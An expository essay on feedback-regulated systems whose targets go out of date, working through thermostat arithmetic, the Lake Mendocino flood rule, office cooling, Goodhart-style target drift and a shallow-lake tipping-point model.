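# Self-regulating systems with outdated setpoints: drift, lock-in and resistance to correction

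## What is a feedback-regulated system, and who sets its target?

A feedback-regulated system measures some variable, compares the measurement with a desired value, and acts to shrink the difference. Thermostats, cruise controls and the hormones that keep blood sugar in a healthy range all work this way. Engineers call the desired value the setpoint. Much of control theory, the branch of engineering that studies such systems, is about reaching the setpoint quickly and staying there. A setpoint is outdated when it no longer serves the purpose for which somebody chose it. Good regulation then causes harm, because it keeps the variable at the wrong value more reliably than bad regulation would. Ecologists have found this problem in managed ecosystems, and economists have found something similar in markets where software sets the prices. The problem matters more as AI systems take over decisions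 about who gets computing power, credit or care.

### The loop, with numbers

A heated room has all the parts of a feedback-regulated system. A thermometer, the sensor, measures the temperature. The thermostat subtracts the measurement from the setpoint, say 20 degrees Celsius, to get the error. The controller turns the error into a command for more or less heat, and the boiler, the actuator, carries it out. The heat changes the temperature and the thermometer measures it again, which closes the loop. Anything else that changes the temperature, such as an open window or a room full of guests, is a disturbance. The controller responds to the error whatever its cause, so it needs no information about the disturbance itself.

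Suppose a controller has a target of 20 degrees, and room temperature equals heating plus disturbance, both measured in degrees. At first there is no disturbance, and 20 degrees of heating keep the room at 20. Then someone opens a window, which lowers the temperature by 4 degrees, and leaves it open. Once per period, the controller changes the heating by half the current error, which is the target minus the room temperature. The room has dropped to 16, so the error is 4 and the heating rises by 2, which brings the room to 18. The error is now 2, so the heating rises by 1 and the room reaches 19. The temperature then rises to 19.5, 19.75 and so on, approaching 20.

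A controller that sets the heating at 20 plus half the current error gives a worse result than one that adds half the error to the previous heating level. The first uses proportional control, in which the size of the correction depends only on the current error.

| Period | Heating, adding up errors | Room | Heating, proportional only | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window opens | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
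| 1 | 22 | 18 | 22 | 18 |
| 2 | 23 | 19 | 21 | 17 |
| 3 | 23.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 23.75 | 19.75 | 21.25 | 17.25 |
| In the long run | 24 | 20 | 21.33 | 17.33 |

Under the proportional rule, the room never gets back to 20, because the extra heating lasts only as long as there is an error. A stronger response shrinks the gap but doesn't close it. Åström and Murray (2020) show the same thing in *Feedback Systems*, a standard engineering textbook. As they raise the strength of the proportional response in a simulated process from 1 to 2 to 5, the lasting error falls from 50 percent of the desired change to 33 and then 17 percent. At a strength of 8, the system becomes unstable.

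The rule that returns the room to 20 uses integral action, which means that the controller adds up past errors and keeps adjusting its output until the error is zero. In the example, the errors are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which sum to 8, and half of 8 is the 4 units of heating needed to offset the loss through the window. Åström and Murray give a short proof that if such a system settles, its error must be zero, a property engineers sometimes call "the magic of integral action". Once the system has settled, the controller's output and the error have both stopped changing. If that constant error were not zero, its running sum would still be changing, and so would the output, which means the system would not have settled.

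The proof requires only that the process have a steady state; the process can be nonlinear and can change over time. A real system may not have a steady state. If the boiler cannot deliver more than 22 units, the room stops at 18 and the running sum keeps growing without effect. A controller that reacts too strongly can also miss the steady state. If the heating changes by one and a half times the error, the room swings from 16 to 22 to 19 to 20.5 before it settles, and if it changes by more than twice the error, the swings keep growing. When the system does reach a steady state, integral action cancels a constant disturbance completely. Integral action is also very common. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97 percent of the regulatory controllers used the family of methods that includes integral action.

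Both rules in the table are negative feedback because they push against the error, while positive feedback pushes in the same direction as the error. If the thermostat is wired backwards, so that the heating falls by half the error when the room is too cold, the room with the open window cools from 16 to 14, then 11, then 6.5. Positive feedback of this kind tends to move a system away from where it was until something else stops it.

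With a setpoint of 26 instead of 20 and the same window, the room goes to 22, 24, 25 and 25.5. The errors are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, as before, because each error is half the one before it whatever the setpoint. So an engineer who had only the record of errors could not tell a sensible setpoint from an absurd one. No step in the loop checks whether 20 is the right temperature, and a better controller would reach 20 sooner without checking it either.

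### Who moves the setpoint

Something outside the loop has to check whether its setpoint is still right. We can think of a fast loop that holds the setpoint and a slow loop that determines whether the setpoint should change. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby built a theory of adaptation on such a pair of loops.

Chris Argyris used the thermostat to make the same distinction for organisations. In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, Argyris (1991) describes a thermostat that turns on the heat below 68 degrees Fahrenheit (20 Celsius) as performing "single-loop" learning. One that could ask "Why am I set at 68 degrees?" and then look for a temperature that heats the room more economically would be engaged in "double-loop" learning. Even the second thermostat would not check whether the room should be heated at all, so it would keep heating the house after the family had moved out.

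Large industrial plants have the same difficulty. Åström and Murray describe layered control systems in which high-level controllers give setpoints to simpler controllers below them. An upper layer can therefore serve as the slow loop for the layer beneath it. But the upper layer has its own goal, and adding another layer above it only raises the same question about that layer, so at some point a person or an institution has to say what the whole system is for.

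The target temperature in a house is easy to adjust because the same person wants the warmth, pays for it and can change the setting. When the occupant feels cold or sees the heating bill, they turn the dial.

In a fishery these roles belong to different people. Officials run the fast loop during the season by adding up the landings and stopping the fishing when the total reaches the quota. Scientists estimate how many fish are left, and a ministry or fisheries council uses their estimate to set the next quota. Often a formula links the quota to a target size for the stock. The yearly adjustment is then fairly routine, and the real slow loop is run by whoever can decide that the target size no longer makes sense, for instance because the sea has warmed.

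No one directly sets a market's target. Customers can shift prices by not buying, new firms by undercutting old ones, a competition authority by investigating, and a legislature by changing the rules, but it may be nobody's job to notice when prices need to change.

Having someone in charge of the slow loop doesn't guarantee that it runs. Argyris studied management consultants for fifteen years and found that people who were very good at solving problems were often bad at questioning how they had framed them. In one case a client was largely satisfied with a project, but the manager thought the team had fallen short of what the firm had promised. The manager called a meeting, invited criticism and spent about three hours going over his own mistakes. When he then asked the team about theirs, the members blamed the client and their superiors. Argyris's explanation is that these people had rarely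 failed, and so had never learned how to learn from failure. He based this interpretation on close observation of one profession, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is elsewhere. Still, it closely fits the example of the heated room, where a working fast loop keeps errors so small that nobody has a reason to look at the setpoint.

### Allocation systems

An allocation system decides who gets how much of something scarce, by price, rank, quota or queue. It counts as AI-run here if a learned model or AI-written code makes the decision or a large part of it.

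Cloud computing, in which companies rent computing capacity by the hour or the second, has the clearest feedback loops. AWS's *Target tracking scaling policies for Application Auto Scaling*, the documentation for a service from Amazon's cloud business, compares the service to a thermostat. The customer picks a metric and a target value, such as average processor use of 50 percent. The service adds capacity when use rises above the target and removes it when use falls below. If ten machines were running at 80 percent, it would add six to bring the average down to 50. The documentation explains that a 50 percent target leaves room for sudden spikes in traffic without too many idle machines. If the spikes stop, that reason no longer applies, but the service keeps holding 50 percent until the customer changes the target.

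This loop needs no AI, but other parts of the cloud now use AI. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a better rule for scheduling tasks in Google's data centres. The rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), algorithms that the agent optimised now run across critical parts of the company's infrastructure. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a learned model that predicts how long each virtual machine (a rented slice of a physical computer) will run, and keeps updating the prediction. Duration matters for allocation because jobs of under ten minutes make up 53 percent of all jobs but use almost no resources, while the few that run for more than thirty days use 18 percent.

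Other familiar cases include retail software that tracks rivals' prices and the retailer's own stock, and changes prices without a person approving each change. Lenders use models that score applicants and approve those above a cut-off, and some public bodies use programs to turn an assessment of a disabled or elderly person into a number of hours of care. These programs range from simple formulas to large learned models.

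The term "setpoint" fits some of these systems better than others. The 50 percent target is a setpoint in the full sense because somebody typed it in. A lender's cut-off is also a written number, but it is the setpoint of a feedback loop only if the lender measures the results and acts on them. Many AI systems instead maximize a score and have no target value at which they stop. In AlphaEvolve's own search, for example, Google Cloud says the agent proposes changes to a program, an evaluation scores them, and the scores guide the next round of proposals. The scoring rule can still go out of date, and the search treats it as fixed, just as the thermostat does its 20 degrees.

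### A market has no written setpoint

Markets are the hardest case. Nobody wrote down a setpoint for them, and a system that returns to a level after a push doesn't necessarily store a target anywhere. If one seller cuts the price for a week, the market price may climb back to its old level even if the market has no setpoint.

Physiologists have argued over whether body weight has a target. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, note that an average middle-aged man in western Europe gains about half a kilogram a year, so the energy he eats and the energy he spends differ by only 0.27 percent. On one account, the brain holds a target level of fat and adjusts appetite and energy use to defend it. In support of this, people who diet or overeat tend to drift back towards their old weight, and their energy use changes in a way that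 resists the loss or gain. On the rival account, fatness has a "settling point", a level that emerges without a target because bigger energy stores themselves raise expenditure. This account more easily explains why so many people have grown heavier since the 1980s. Defenders of the setpoint can reply that the setpoint moved, but Speakman and colleagues object that a point that shifts with social class, marriage and television should not really be called "set". They find that neither model accounts for all the evidence.

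A lasting disturbance distinguishes a system with a setpoint from one that merely settles into balance better than a brief disturbance does. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* defines a setpoint as a value that does not depend on the system's operation and stays the same until someone readjusts it. A room with a thermostat and integral action meets this definition, because it returns to 20 degrees even if a window is left open permanently. With the window open, a room with a constant fire and no thermostat settles at 16 degrees. Both rooms return to 20 degrees once the window is closed, so someone who watched only a brief draught might take them for the same kind of system.

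Most markets look more like the room with the fire. Prices recover after a temporary sale, but a lasting rise in costs usually changes them. The word "setpoint" therefore applies to a market only by analogy, and means the price level the market returns to after a disturbance. Calling that level outdated stretches the analogy further, because nobody chose it for a purpose it could stop serving. It has to be judged against an outside standard, and economists usually use the price that firms would reach by competing.

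### Drift, lock-in and defence against correction

A system can have problems with its setpoint in at least three ways. One is drift, in which the gap between what the system holds steady and what it was meant to achieve gradually widens. For example, a healthy couple set their thermostat to 20°C. Twenty years later, one of them is frail and needs a warmer room, but the thermostat is still set to 20°C.

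Lock-in is a state that persists after its cause has gone, because the system's own feedback sustains it. A simple thermostat doesn't lock in, since the room's temperature follows the dial in both directions. Lock-in also requires some positive feedback. Suppose a factory closes and a lender starts refusing loans in the surrounding town when its model scores applicants there poorly. Shops that cannot borrow shut down, incomes fall, and the scores fall further. A new factory may then open without lending resuming, because the refusals now cause the poverty that keeps the scores low.

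The feedback loop in the table is enough to make a system resist correction. Suppose a lodger finds 20 degrees too warm, has no access to the thermostat, and opens the window to cool the room by 4 degrees. The controller responds as it would to any other disturbance, and integral action removes the effect. After a few periods the thermometer reads 20 again, and the only sign that anyone tried to change the temperature is that the heating runs at 24 units instead of 20. AI safety researchers call the opposite property, accepting correction from those entitled to order it, corrigibility. The thermostat lacks this property towards the lodger, even though it has no preference in the matter.

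## How does a target become wrong while every reading looks normal?

The lodger who opened the window could feel that the room was too warm, but nobody could have learned that from the error, which was back at zero. Call the temperature the occupants need N, the setpoint S, the reading M and the actual temperature A. What matters to the occupants is the gap between what they need and what they get, and that gap has three parts:

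N − A = (N − S) + (S − M) + (M − A)

The middle part, S − M, is the error. Integral action brings it to zero but does not correct the other two parts. Suppose the occupants need 23 degrees, the setpoint is 20, and a faulty thermometer reads 20 when the room is at 18.5. The error is zero, but the room is 4.5 degrees too cold, 3 because of the setpoint and 1.5 because of the thermometer.

A target can become wrong in several ways while every reading looks normal. The need can change while the setpoint stays the same, which Nguy (2026) calls the "misapplied-homeostat problem" in *Allostatic Control Systems*. The reading can stop matching what it is supposed to measure. Or the setpoint can drift towards the system's recent results, so that a poor result soon stops counting as an error.

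### A reservoir rule from 1959

Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, needs empty space to catch floods, but it also needs to store water for towns, farms and salmon through the dry summer. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which owns the dam, balances these needs with a rule curve, which limits how much water operators may store on each date. Under the original curve, 54,000 of the reservoir's 122,400 acre-feet of storage (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) had to stay empty in the rainy season and 11,400 in summer, according to the FIRO Steering Committee's *Preliminary Viability Assessment of Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (2017). That left a winter limit of 68,400 acre-feet. The limit works as a setpoint in one direction only, since operators can release water when the reservoir is above it but depend on rain to raise the level when it is below.

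In December 2012 a large storm pushed the lake about 25,000 acre-feet over the limit. The operators released the extra water, as the rules required, although no further storm was in the forecast. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, 2013 was the driest year on record, and the lake stayed low through 2014. The county water agency had to ask the state for permission to reduce the flows it had to maintain for the river's fish. Yet once the release was over, anyone who compared the lake's level with the curve would have thought the reservoir was well run.

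Since the Corps drew the curve, forecasting had improved and one of the lake's sources of water had shrunk. Almost all floods on this river come from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air from the Pacific, which forecasters can now often predict several days ahead. Operators need about that much warning, because it takes roughly two days to release 10,000 acre-feet without exceeding the safe flow, and the water takes another two or three days to get past the flood-prone town of Guerneville. In 1959, when nobody had such forecasts, a fixed reserve of empty space was a sensible substitute. Part of the lake's water comes through a tunnel from the neighbouring Eel River, and Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020), in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, report that changes at a hydroelectric project had cut those transfers by 56 percent. This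 made the lake harder to refill after a release.

One bad winter doesn't prove that the curve was outdated, because the same release would have looked wise if another big storm had arrived in January 2013. The simulations are better evidence. When the county agency's analysts replayed the years 1985 to 2010 with a flexible rule and forecasts of realistic quality, median storage at the end of the water year rose from 56,220 to 76,277 acre-feet, or 36 percent. The Corps's own modellers tested somewhat different rules and found no extra flood damage in a replay of 1951 to 2010. In 5,000 simulated events, the expected damage rose at most from 10.4 to 10.5 million dollars a year.

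The Corps then let operators depart from the curve for two years. The first was fairly wet, and the second was the third driest in 127 years. By the end of the second winter, the lake held over 11,000 acre-feet more than it otherwise would have, a gain of 19 percent. Two winters provide little evidence about rare floods, so the safety case still depends mostly on the models.

In October 2025 the Corps and its partners signed a new manual, which lets operators keep up to 11,650 acre-feet in the flood space when forecasts allow it. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) describes this as the first change to the flood schedule in the dam's 66 years. The Corps had updated the manual in 1986 for a new power plant and in 2011 for fish habitat, but left the flood schedule unchanged both times,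 so a recent revision date did not show that anyone had reconsidered it.

Many other dams may be in the same position. The Western States Water Council (2025) notes that the Corps adopted its manuals for most western dams before forecasts were reliable enough to use for flood control. It also warns that rainfall forecasts in many western states are still too poor for this, so the old curves may still be the best available there.

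### Cold offices

Office temperatures are a better-known but weaker example. In *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand*, Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt (2015) argued that indoor climate rules rest on a comfort model from the 1960s. The model's standard value for body heat output is based on an average man, and they estimated that it may be up to 35 percent too high for women. Science News' *Building standards aren’t to blame for chilly offices* gives the value as 58 watts per square metre of body surface, for a 40-year-old man weighing 70 kilograms. Kingma measured 16 young women doing light office work and found that they averaged 48 watts per square metre, so the standard value was about 21 percent too high for them.

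The heat values seem to be out of date. *Dynamics of metabolic rate in male individuals* traces the figures for typing, filing and similar work to a 1967 book and notes that nobody challenged them for nearly 50 years. When researchers measured men and women doing these tasks, the results didn't match the book's figures.

It is much less clear that these values make offices cold. REHVA, a federation of European heating and ventilation associations, pointed out in a rebuttal that the standards are based on laboratory tests of equal numbers of men and women. In the largest set, where both did the same seated work in similar clothes, 488 men preferred 25.4 degrees on average and 488 women preferred 25.8. The women produced less heat but also lost less of it, because their skin was slightly cooler and they sweated less. Gail Brager, a building scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that the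 standards depend on how people rated their own comfort, and that she wouldn't expect a better range of metabolic values to change the model.

The thermostat setting is a more likely cause than the male heat value. Science News cites a 2009 study of 100 office buildings in which the temperature averaged 22.9 degrees in summer and 23.4 in winter, so offices were colder in the season when workers wore lighter clothes. In *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021) analysed 38,851 survey responses from 435 US office buildings. They found that 38 percent of respondents were dissatisfied with the temperature, while the comfort standard allows for 20 percent, and that women made up nearly two-thirds of the dissatisfied. The team suspects that thermostats were set lower than necessary and cooling systems were badly configured. It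 still considers the male heat value a possible contributor, but its data can't settle the cause.

The cooling equipment may be working perfectly, holding a room at the chosen 22 degrees while people sit in blankets. The setting may have suited only men in suits from the start, and the evidence doesn't show that it was once right and then became outdated.

### When the reading and the reality separate

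Sensors age, and feedback can hide the fault. Suppose the thermometer in the heated room drifts, reading another 0.2 degrees too high each year. If the heating were constant, the owner might notice the reading rise every winter. A thermostat, however, reduces the heating a little each year to keep the reading at 20. After ten years the reading is still 20, but the room is at 18 and the heating runs at 18 units instead of 20. The only trace in the records is a lower fuel bill, which few owners investigate.

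Something similar happens in reservoirs. A lake's level is a convenient measure of how much water it holds, but as silt builds up on the bottom, the same level means less water. In *Army Corps of Engineers* (2016), a US Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, officials describe a reservoir so silted up that they were running it 22 feet (almost 7 metres) above the approved plan. These operators had noticed the problem, but if they had kept to the approved level, their readings would have looked normal while the reservoir held less water than the plan assumed.

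A sensor can also be accurate but measure too few variables. The Conversation's *Why is it so cold in here?* points out that most office air conditioners control only air temperature, while comfort also depends on humidity, air movement and the heat that walls and windows radiate. Someone sitting next to a cold window can feel chilly even when the air is exactly at the setpoint.

Goodhart's law is about measures that go wrong because people use them as targets, unlike the measures in the cases above, which would have been just as faulty anyway. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. A measure may follow a goal closely as long as people have no reason to change the measure. Once they have to hit a number, they look for the easiest way to do it,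 which may do nothing for the goal.

Suppose a city wants its potholes mended and gives its road crew a target of 100 closed reports a week. A proper repair takes two hours. A quick patch takes one hour and also closes the report, but it washes out in the next heavy rain. With 200 hours of labour a week, the crew can do 100 proper repairs. Then the city cuts the hours, and the crew does as many proper repairs as it can while still closing 100 reports, and patches the rest.

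| Crew hours | Proper repairs | Quick patches | Reports closed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 180 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 140 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

The city sees no error until the crew has stopped making proper repairs altogether, and by then half the labour is gone. The patched holes open up again, so residents keep filing new reports and the crew always has more to close.

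Even an honest count can depend more on policy than on what it is meant to measure. In a newspaper column, the American systems analyst Donella Meadows (1991) wrote that New York declared 311 beach closings because of pollution in one year, while Maryland declared none. She explained that Maryland didn't close beaches, so its water wasn't necessarily clean. An official told to reduce closings could quickly do so by leaving polluted beaches open. The same weakness affects allocation systems that rely on proxies, such as health-care software that used the cost of patients' past care to judge how ill they were.

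### Targets that follow results

Meadows's column was mainly about another problem, which she called "drift to low performance". People make an effort when they see a gap between their goal and their present state, but they can also close the gap by lowering the goal. Meadows had once aimed to run six miles, then four, then two, and by the time of the column she had stopped running. She saw the same drift in the US federal deficit. A deficit of $100 billion had once seemed shameful, later it took $200 billion to alarm the press, and in 1991 the deficit was heading past $300 billion with little comment.

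A simple rule for updating a target can make it drift while every reading looks normal. Suppose a railway aims to run 1,000 trains a week and always falls 4 percent short of its target. Each year the managers set a "realistic" new target halfway between the last target and the last result, so the target shrinks by 2 percent a year.

| Year | Target | Result | Shortfall against this year's target | Shortfall against the first target |
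|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 960 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 980 | 941 | 39 | 59 |
| 2 | 960 | 922 | 38 | 78 |
| 10 | 817 | 784 | 33 | 216 |
| 20 | 668 | 641 | 27 | 359 |

Every annual report shows the same small miss of 4 percent, and the miss shrinks when counted in trains. Yet after twenty years the railway runs a third fewer trains than it did at the start. The averaging rule moves the target towards the results, regardless of how many trains passengers need. The target would rise if the railway beat it by 4 percent every year, but it drops in an organisation that usually misses it slightly.

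In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a related problem, which he called the shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. Suppose a stock of 1,000 tonnes shrinks by 1 percent a year. A scientist with a career of 30 years sees it fall to 740 tonnes. Her successor takes 740 as normal and sees it fall to 547, and the next one sees it fall from 547 to 405. Each sees a loss of 26 percent, but the total loss is 60 percent. Unlike the railway managers, none of these scientists ever lowered a standard; it fell each time one retired and a successor took over. A law that requires a stock to recover to its level of twenty years ago can then make a depleted stock the official target.

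Meadows's remedy was to "hold goals absolute" whatever the recent results, or to base them on the best past performance instead of the worst. That would have worked for the railway, where a fixed target of 1,000 would have shown the shortfall growing. At Lake Mendocino, though, the problem was that the Corps kept its winter limit fixed for 66 years. *Introducing the Systems Archetypes*, from *The Systems Thinker*, accepts that lowering a goal is sometimes right and says the key challenge is to tell a legitimate adjustment from an eroding goal.

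The reason for the change matters. If the railway runs fewer trains because fewer people travel, it is responding to a change in need, whereas if it lowers the target because it keeps falling short, it is only adjusting the target to match its results. But managers who keep missing a target have a strong incentive to conclude that fewer people want to travel.

### Why nobody looks

Bad targets may last because success removes the warnings that would lead people to question them, as with Argyris's consultants. They may also last because the people who chose the number have left and their reasons were lost. The Corps of Engineers is a good case for testing both explanations because it runs flood control at 841 dams, and its regulations call for a review of every reservoir manual at least once every ten years.

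GAO interviewed officials in 15 of the Corps's 38 districts, and in all 15 they said they didn't document their reviews, because they considered reviewing part of the daily routine of running a dam. This fits the idea that smooth operation makes a separate review seem unnecessary. Officials in four districts said the loss of institutional knowledge made reviews harder. In one of these, nobody who had worked on one manual was still there and no supporting papers survived, so the staff didn't know why their predecessors had written it that way.

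But GAO also found districts that had checked their manuals and knew they were out of date. They had asked for money to revise them and hadn't received it, because repairs to equipment and levees usually came first. One district spent about 100,000 dollars revising a single section of a manual. Another spent over 10 million dollars and more than 25 years on a manual covering several projects, mostly because of lawsuits. Some officials said that the longer they put off a revision, the bigger and more expensive it became. These districts lacked money or authority, so more vigilance wouldn't have helped.

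Workarounds made it easier to put off revising the manuals. The staff at the silted reservoir relied on handwritten notes and their own experience. In a California district, officials said they didn't need to revise the manual because a temporary exemption had let operators hold back storm water during the 2014 drought. The Corps argued, reasonably, that the manuals allow for a wide range of conditions and that an old one isn't necessarily a bad one. But only one of its eight divisions tracked whether the written plans matched what operators were doing, so the Corps couldn't say how many of the old manuals were still good.

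The reviews that did happen mostly fit the idea that people need an alarm. One district changed its storage limits after a flood. At Lake Mendocino the alarm was the drought. The Western States Water Council calls the county water agency's willingness to reopen the manual the foundation of the effort. The agency had lost water it could have used, so it had a reason to question a limit that the dam's operators were meeting. In both cases the signal came from damage or scarcity outside the loop, not from comparing the lake level with the rule curve.

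Other reviews happened without a disaster. Some districts revised manuals because of weaknesses found in regular dam safety inspections. In 2005 one district checked a number of its manuals because nobody had revised them for a long time. Congress ordered GAO's audit in a 2014 law, and GAO records that in November 2018 the Corps issued guidance on what counts as a review and set up a central database to track which manuals need revision. So a schedule or an outside auditor can also prompt a review. The Corps kept so few records of reviews without a disaster that it is hard to say how often they succeed.

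Offices are the clearest counterexample to the idea that success silences the warnings, because the warnings there are constant. More than a third of the workers in the survey by Parkinson and colleagues were unhappy with the temperature, most often citing a lack of control over it. Bjarne Olesen, an indoor-climate researcher in Denmark, told Science News that energy in the United States is too cheap for anyone to have much reason to turn the cooling down. Workers who feel cold can't change the setting, and whoever can is either comfortable or pays too little for the wasted energy to notice.

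Change can be slow even with a clear warning, a willing owner and a good alternative. The Lake Mendocino committee formed in 2014, and the Corps approved the first trial in 2018. The new manual was signed almost thirteen years after the December 2012 release. Sonoma Water, the county agency, hopes to have an updated manual by 2030 for Lake Sonoma, the larger reservoir in the same river basin.

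## Why can steady control push an ecosystem into collapse, and why does it not come back?

Rain could refill Lake Mendocino, and the Corps could rewrite its rule. Some other lakes don't recover as easily. When too much phosphorus from farms or sewage reaches a clear, shallow lake, algae can take over and turn the water green. The water may stay green even after the phosphorus falls to a level at which the lake used to be clear. Ecologists call an abrupt change from one self-sustaining state to another a regime shift. If a lake can be either clear or green under the same outside conditions, it has alternative stable states. Such a lake also shows hysteresis, which means undoing the change takes more than reversing what caused it.

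*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes how the clear and cloudy states each sustain themselves. Underwater plants take up nutrients, hold the mud in place and shelter the water fleas that eat algae. This keeps the water clear, which helps the plants grow. Once the plants are gone, fish eat the water fleas and stir up mud as they feed on the bottom, so the water stays too cloudy for plants to return.

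### The lake model

The same paper gives a one-line model of such a lake. With its constants set to simple values, the model is:

dx/dt = a − bx + x⁸/(1 + x⁸)

Here x is the amount of nutrients in the algae that cloud the water, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The input a comes from outside the lake, for instance from a sewage works. The lake loses nutrients at the rate bx, with b set to 1 in what follows. The last term is recycling, the return of nutrients to the water from within the lake. Recycling works almost like a switch, adding 0.004 when x is 0.5, 0.5 when x is 1, and 0.96 when x is 1.5. It is a positive feedback because more nutrients in the water cause more to return.

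The lake is at rest when dx/dt is zero, which means that

a = x − x⁸/(1 + x⁸)

As x grows from zero, the right-hand side rises, then falls, then rises again. The lake tips at the two turning points, which mathematicians call folds. The slope there is zero, so

8x⁷ = (1 + x⁸)²

This equation has two positive solutions, about 0.7675 and 1.204. At the first, both sides come to 1.255, and at the second both come to about 29.3. Putting the two values of x back into the formula for a gives the inputs at which the lake tips:

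0.7675 − 0.1204/1.1204 = 0.660

1.204 − 4.416/5.416 = 0.389

Between these two inputs the lake has three resting points. With an input of 0.5, they are at x = 0.504, 1 and 1.452. The middle one is unstable because a small rise in x there raises recycling twice as much as it raises losses, so x keeps climbing. This middle point separates the clear state from the green one.

| Input a | x if the lake has been clear | x if the lake has been green | Sudden rise in x that would tip a clear lake |
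|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | none would |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.27 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 1.57 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 1.68 | 1.68 | already green |

If the input rises slowly from 0.3, the lake stays clear until just past 0.66, where x jumps from 0.77 to 1.64. Cutting the input back to 0.6 or 0.5 barely helps. The water clears only when the input falls below 0.39, and then x drops from 1.20 to 0.39.

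The clear lake shows little sign of the danger. As the input rises from 0.4 to 0.6, x rises by about the same amount, from 0.40 to 0.62, but the shock needed to tip the lake shrinks from 0.74 to 0.28. Ecologists use "resilience" to mean the size of the largest shock a state can absorb.

Suppose a regulator caps the input at 0.5 and the sewage works meets the cap exactly. This is a reasonable target while the lake is clear. Then a storm washes in enough soil to push x above 1, and the lake turns green and stays green at the same input. The sewage works still records zero error, although the storm has made its target out of date.

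The regulator could restore the lake by holding the input below 0.39 until the water cleared. Alternatively, someone could push x below 1 by other means, and a cap of 0.5 would then work again. Lake managers have done something like this by removing fish. Scheffer and colleagues cite whole-lake experiments in which a large but temporary cut in fish numbers brought back lasting clear water, as long as nutrient levels weren't too high.

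How hard recovery is depends on the loss rate b. If b is above about 2.03, losses always outpace recycling and the lake turns green gradually, without a jump or hysteresis. If b is below about 0.69, the green state survives even with no input. The exponent matters too. *From 0D to 1D spatial models using OCMat* (2015) describes a well-known version that uses x² instead of x⁸. With b at 1, that lake has no tipping point because its recycling never rises steeply enough.

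These numbers therefore describe a type of behaviour, and no real lake has a tipping point of 0.66. Wagener writes in *Shallow lake economics run deep* that the shallow-lake model economists use essentially captures only the possibility of a sudden shift. Wagener sees this as an advantage because conclusions from such a simple model are likely to apply in many other settings.

### Fast swings and slow swings

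People who manage ecosystems have good reasons to want them steady. Fishing crews, farmers and water companies can plan better if next year looks like this year. Steadiness can also protect an ecosystem. For example, a clear lake with an input of 0.6 tips if one storm adds 0.28 to x.

But the timing of the swings matters as well as their size. If one unit of time is a year and the model lake's input alternates yearly between 0.75 and 0.45, averaging 0.6, x settles into a cycle between about 0.55 and 0.70 and the lake stays clear. An input of 0.75 is well above the tipping point, but each high-input year ends before x has risen far.

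If the input instead stays at 0.75 for five years and then at 0.45 for five, x passes 1 after about three years and reaches about 1.55 by the end of the fifth. In the five low years it falls only to about 1.4, because 0.45 is still above the recovery point. The average input and the size of the swings are the same as before, but the lake turns green and stays green.

In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) tested what happens when managers smooth out fast swings. The "safe operating space" is the range of conditions in which an ecosystem is unlikely to cross a known threshold. They simulated a lake, a fishery and a cattle range, with and without a manager who tries to reduce variation over two to four years.

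Their lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin and tracks phosphorus in both the sediment and the water. Below a load of 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre per year, the lake stays clear. Between 1.47 and 1.84, it cycles as phosphorus moves back and forth between sediment and water. Above 1.84, it settles into a green state with algal blooms. This cycling range differs from the range of 0.39 to 0.66 in the simple model, where the lake can rest in either state.

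The manager of this lake runs a sewage works and makes small, brief changes to its discharge to offset recent shocks. These changes made water quality steadier over periods shorter than about six years and less steady over longer ones. The lake also left the clear state at a lower load than it did without the manager.

In the fishery, overfishing can make the population collapse to a low level. Carpenter and colleagues tried two kinds of smoothing. In one, an imaginary manager measures environmental shocks directly and dampens their short-term variation. In the other, which is more realistic, the manager monitors the total catch and keeps it even from year to year. In both, short-term variation fell, long-term variation rose, and the fish population collapsed at a lower harvest rate.

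Keeping the catch constant can harm a fish stock. Suppose a stock of 1,000 tonnes supports a catch of 200 tonnes, or 20 percent, and a bad year halves the stock. If the crew still takes 20 percent, the catch falls to 100 tonnes. If a manager holds the catch at 200 tonnes to keep supply steady, the crew takes 40 percent of the weakened stock, which makes the shortage in the sea deeper and longer.

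On the cattle range, grass competes with trees and shrubs. Heavy grazing during a drought can turn the grassland into woodland, sometimes permanently. The manager tries to keep the amount of grass steady by burning, cutting or poisoning the woody plants. In the model, grass declined gradually as the herd grew if the manager didn't smooth out its variation. When the manager did, the grass collapsed at a herd size it could otherwise have supported, leaving only woody plants.

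Carpenter and colleagues also simulated the opposite policy on the range, in which the manager reduces the slow swings and accepts larger fast ones. Under this policy, grass stayed abundant at every herd size they tried. They concede that managers and the public may not want this, because the yearly supply becomes less predictable.

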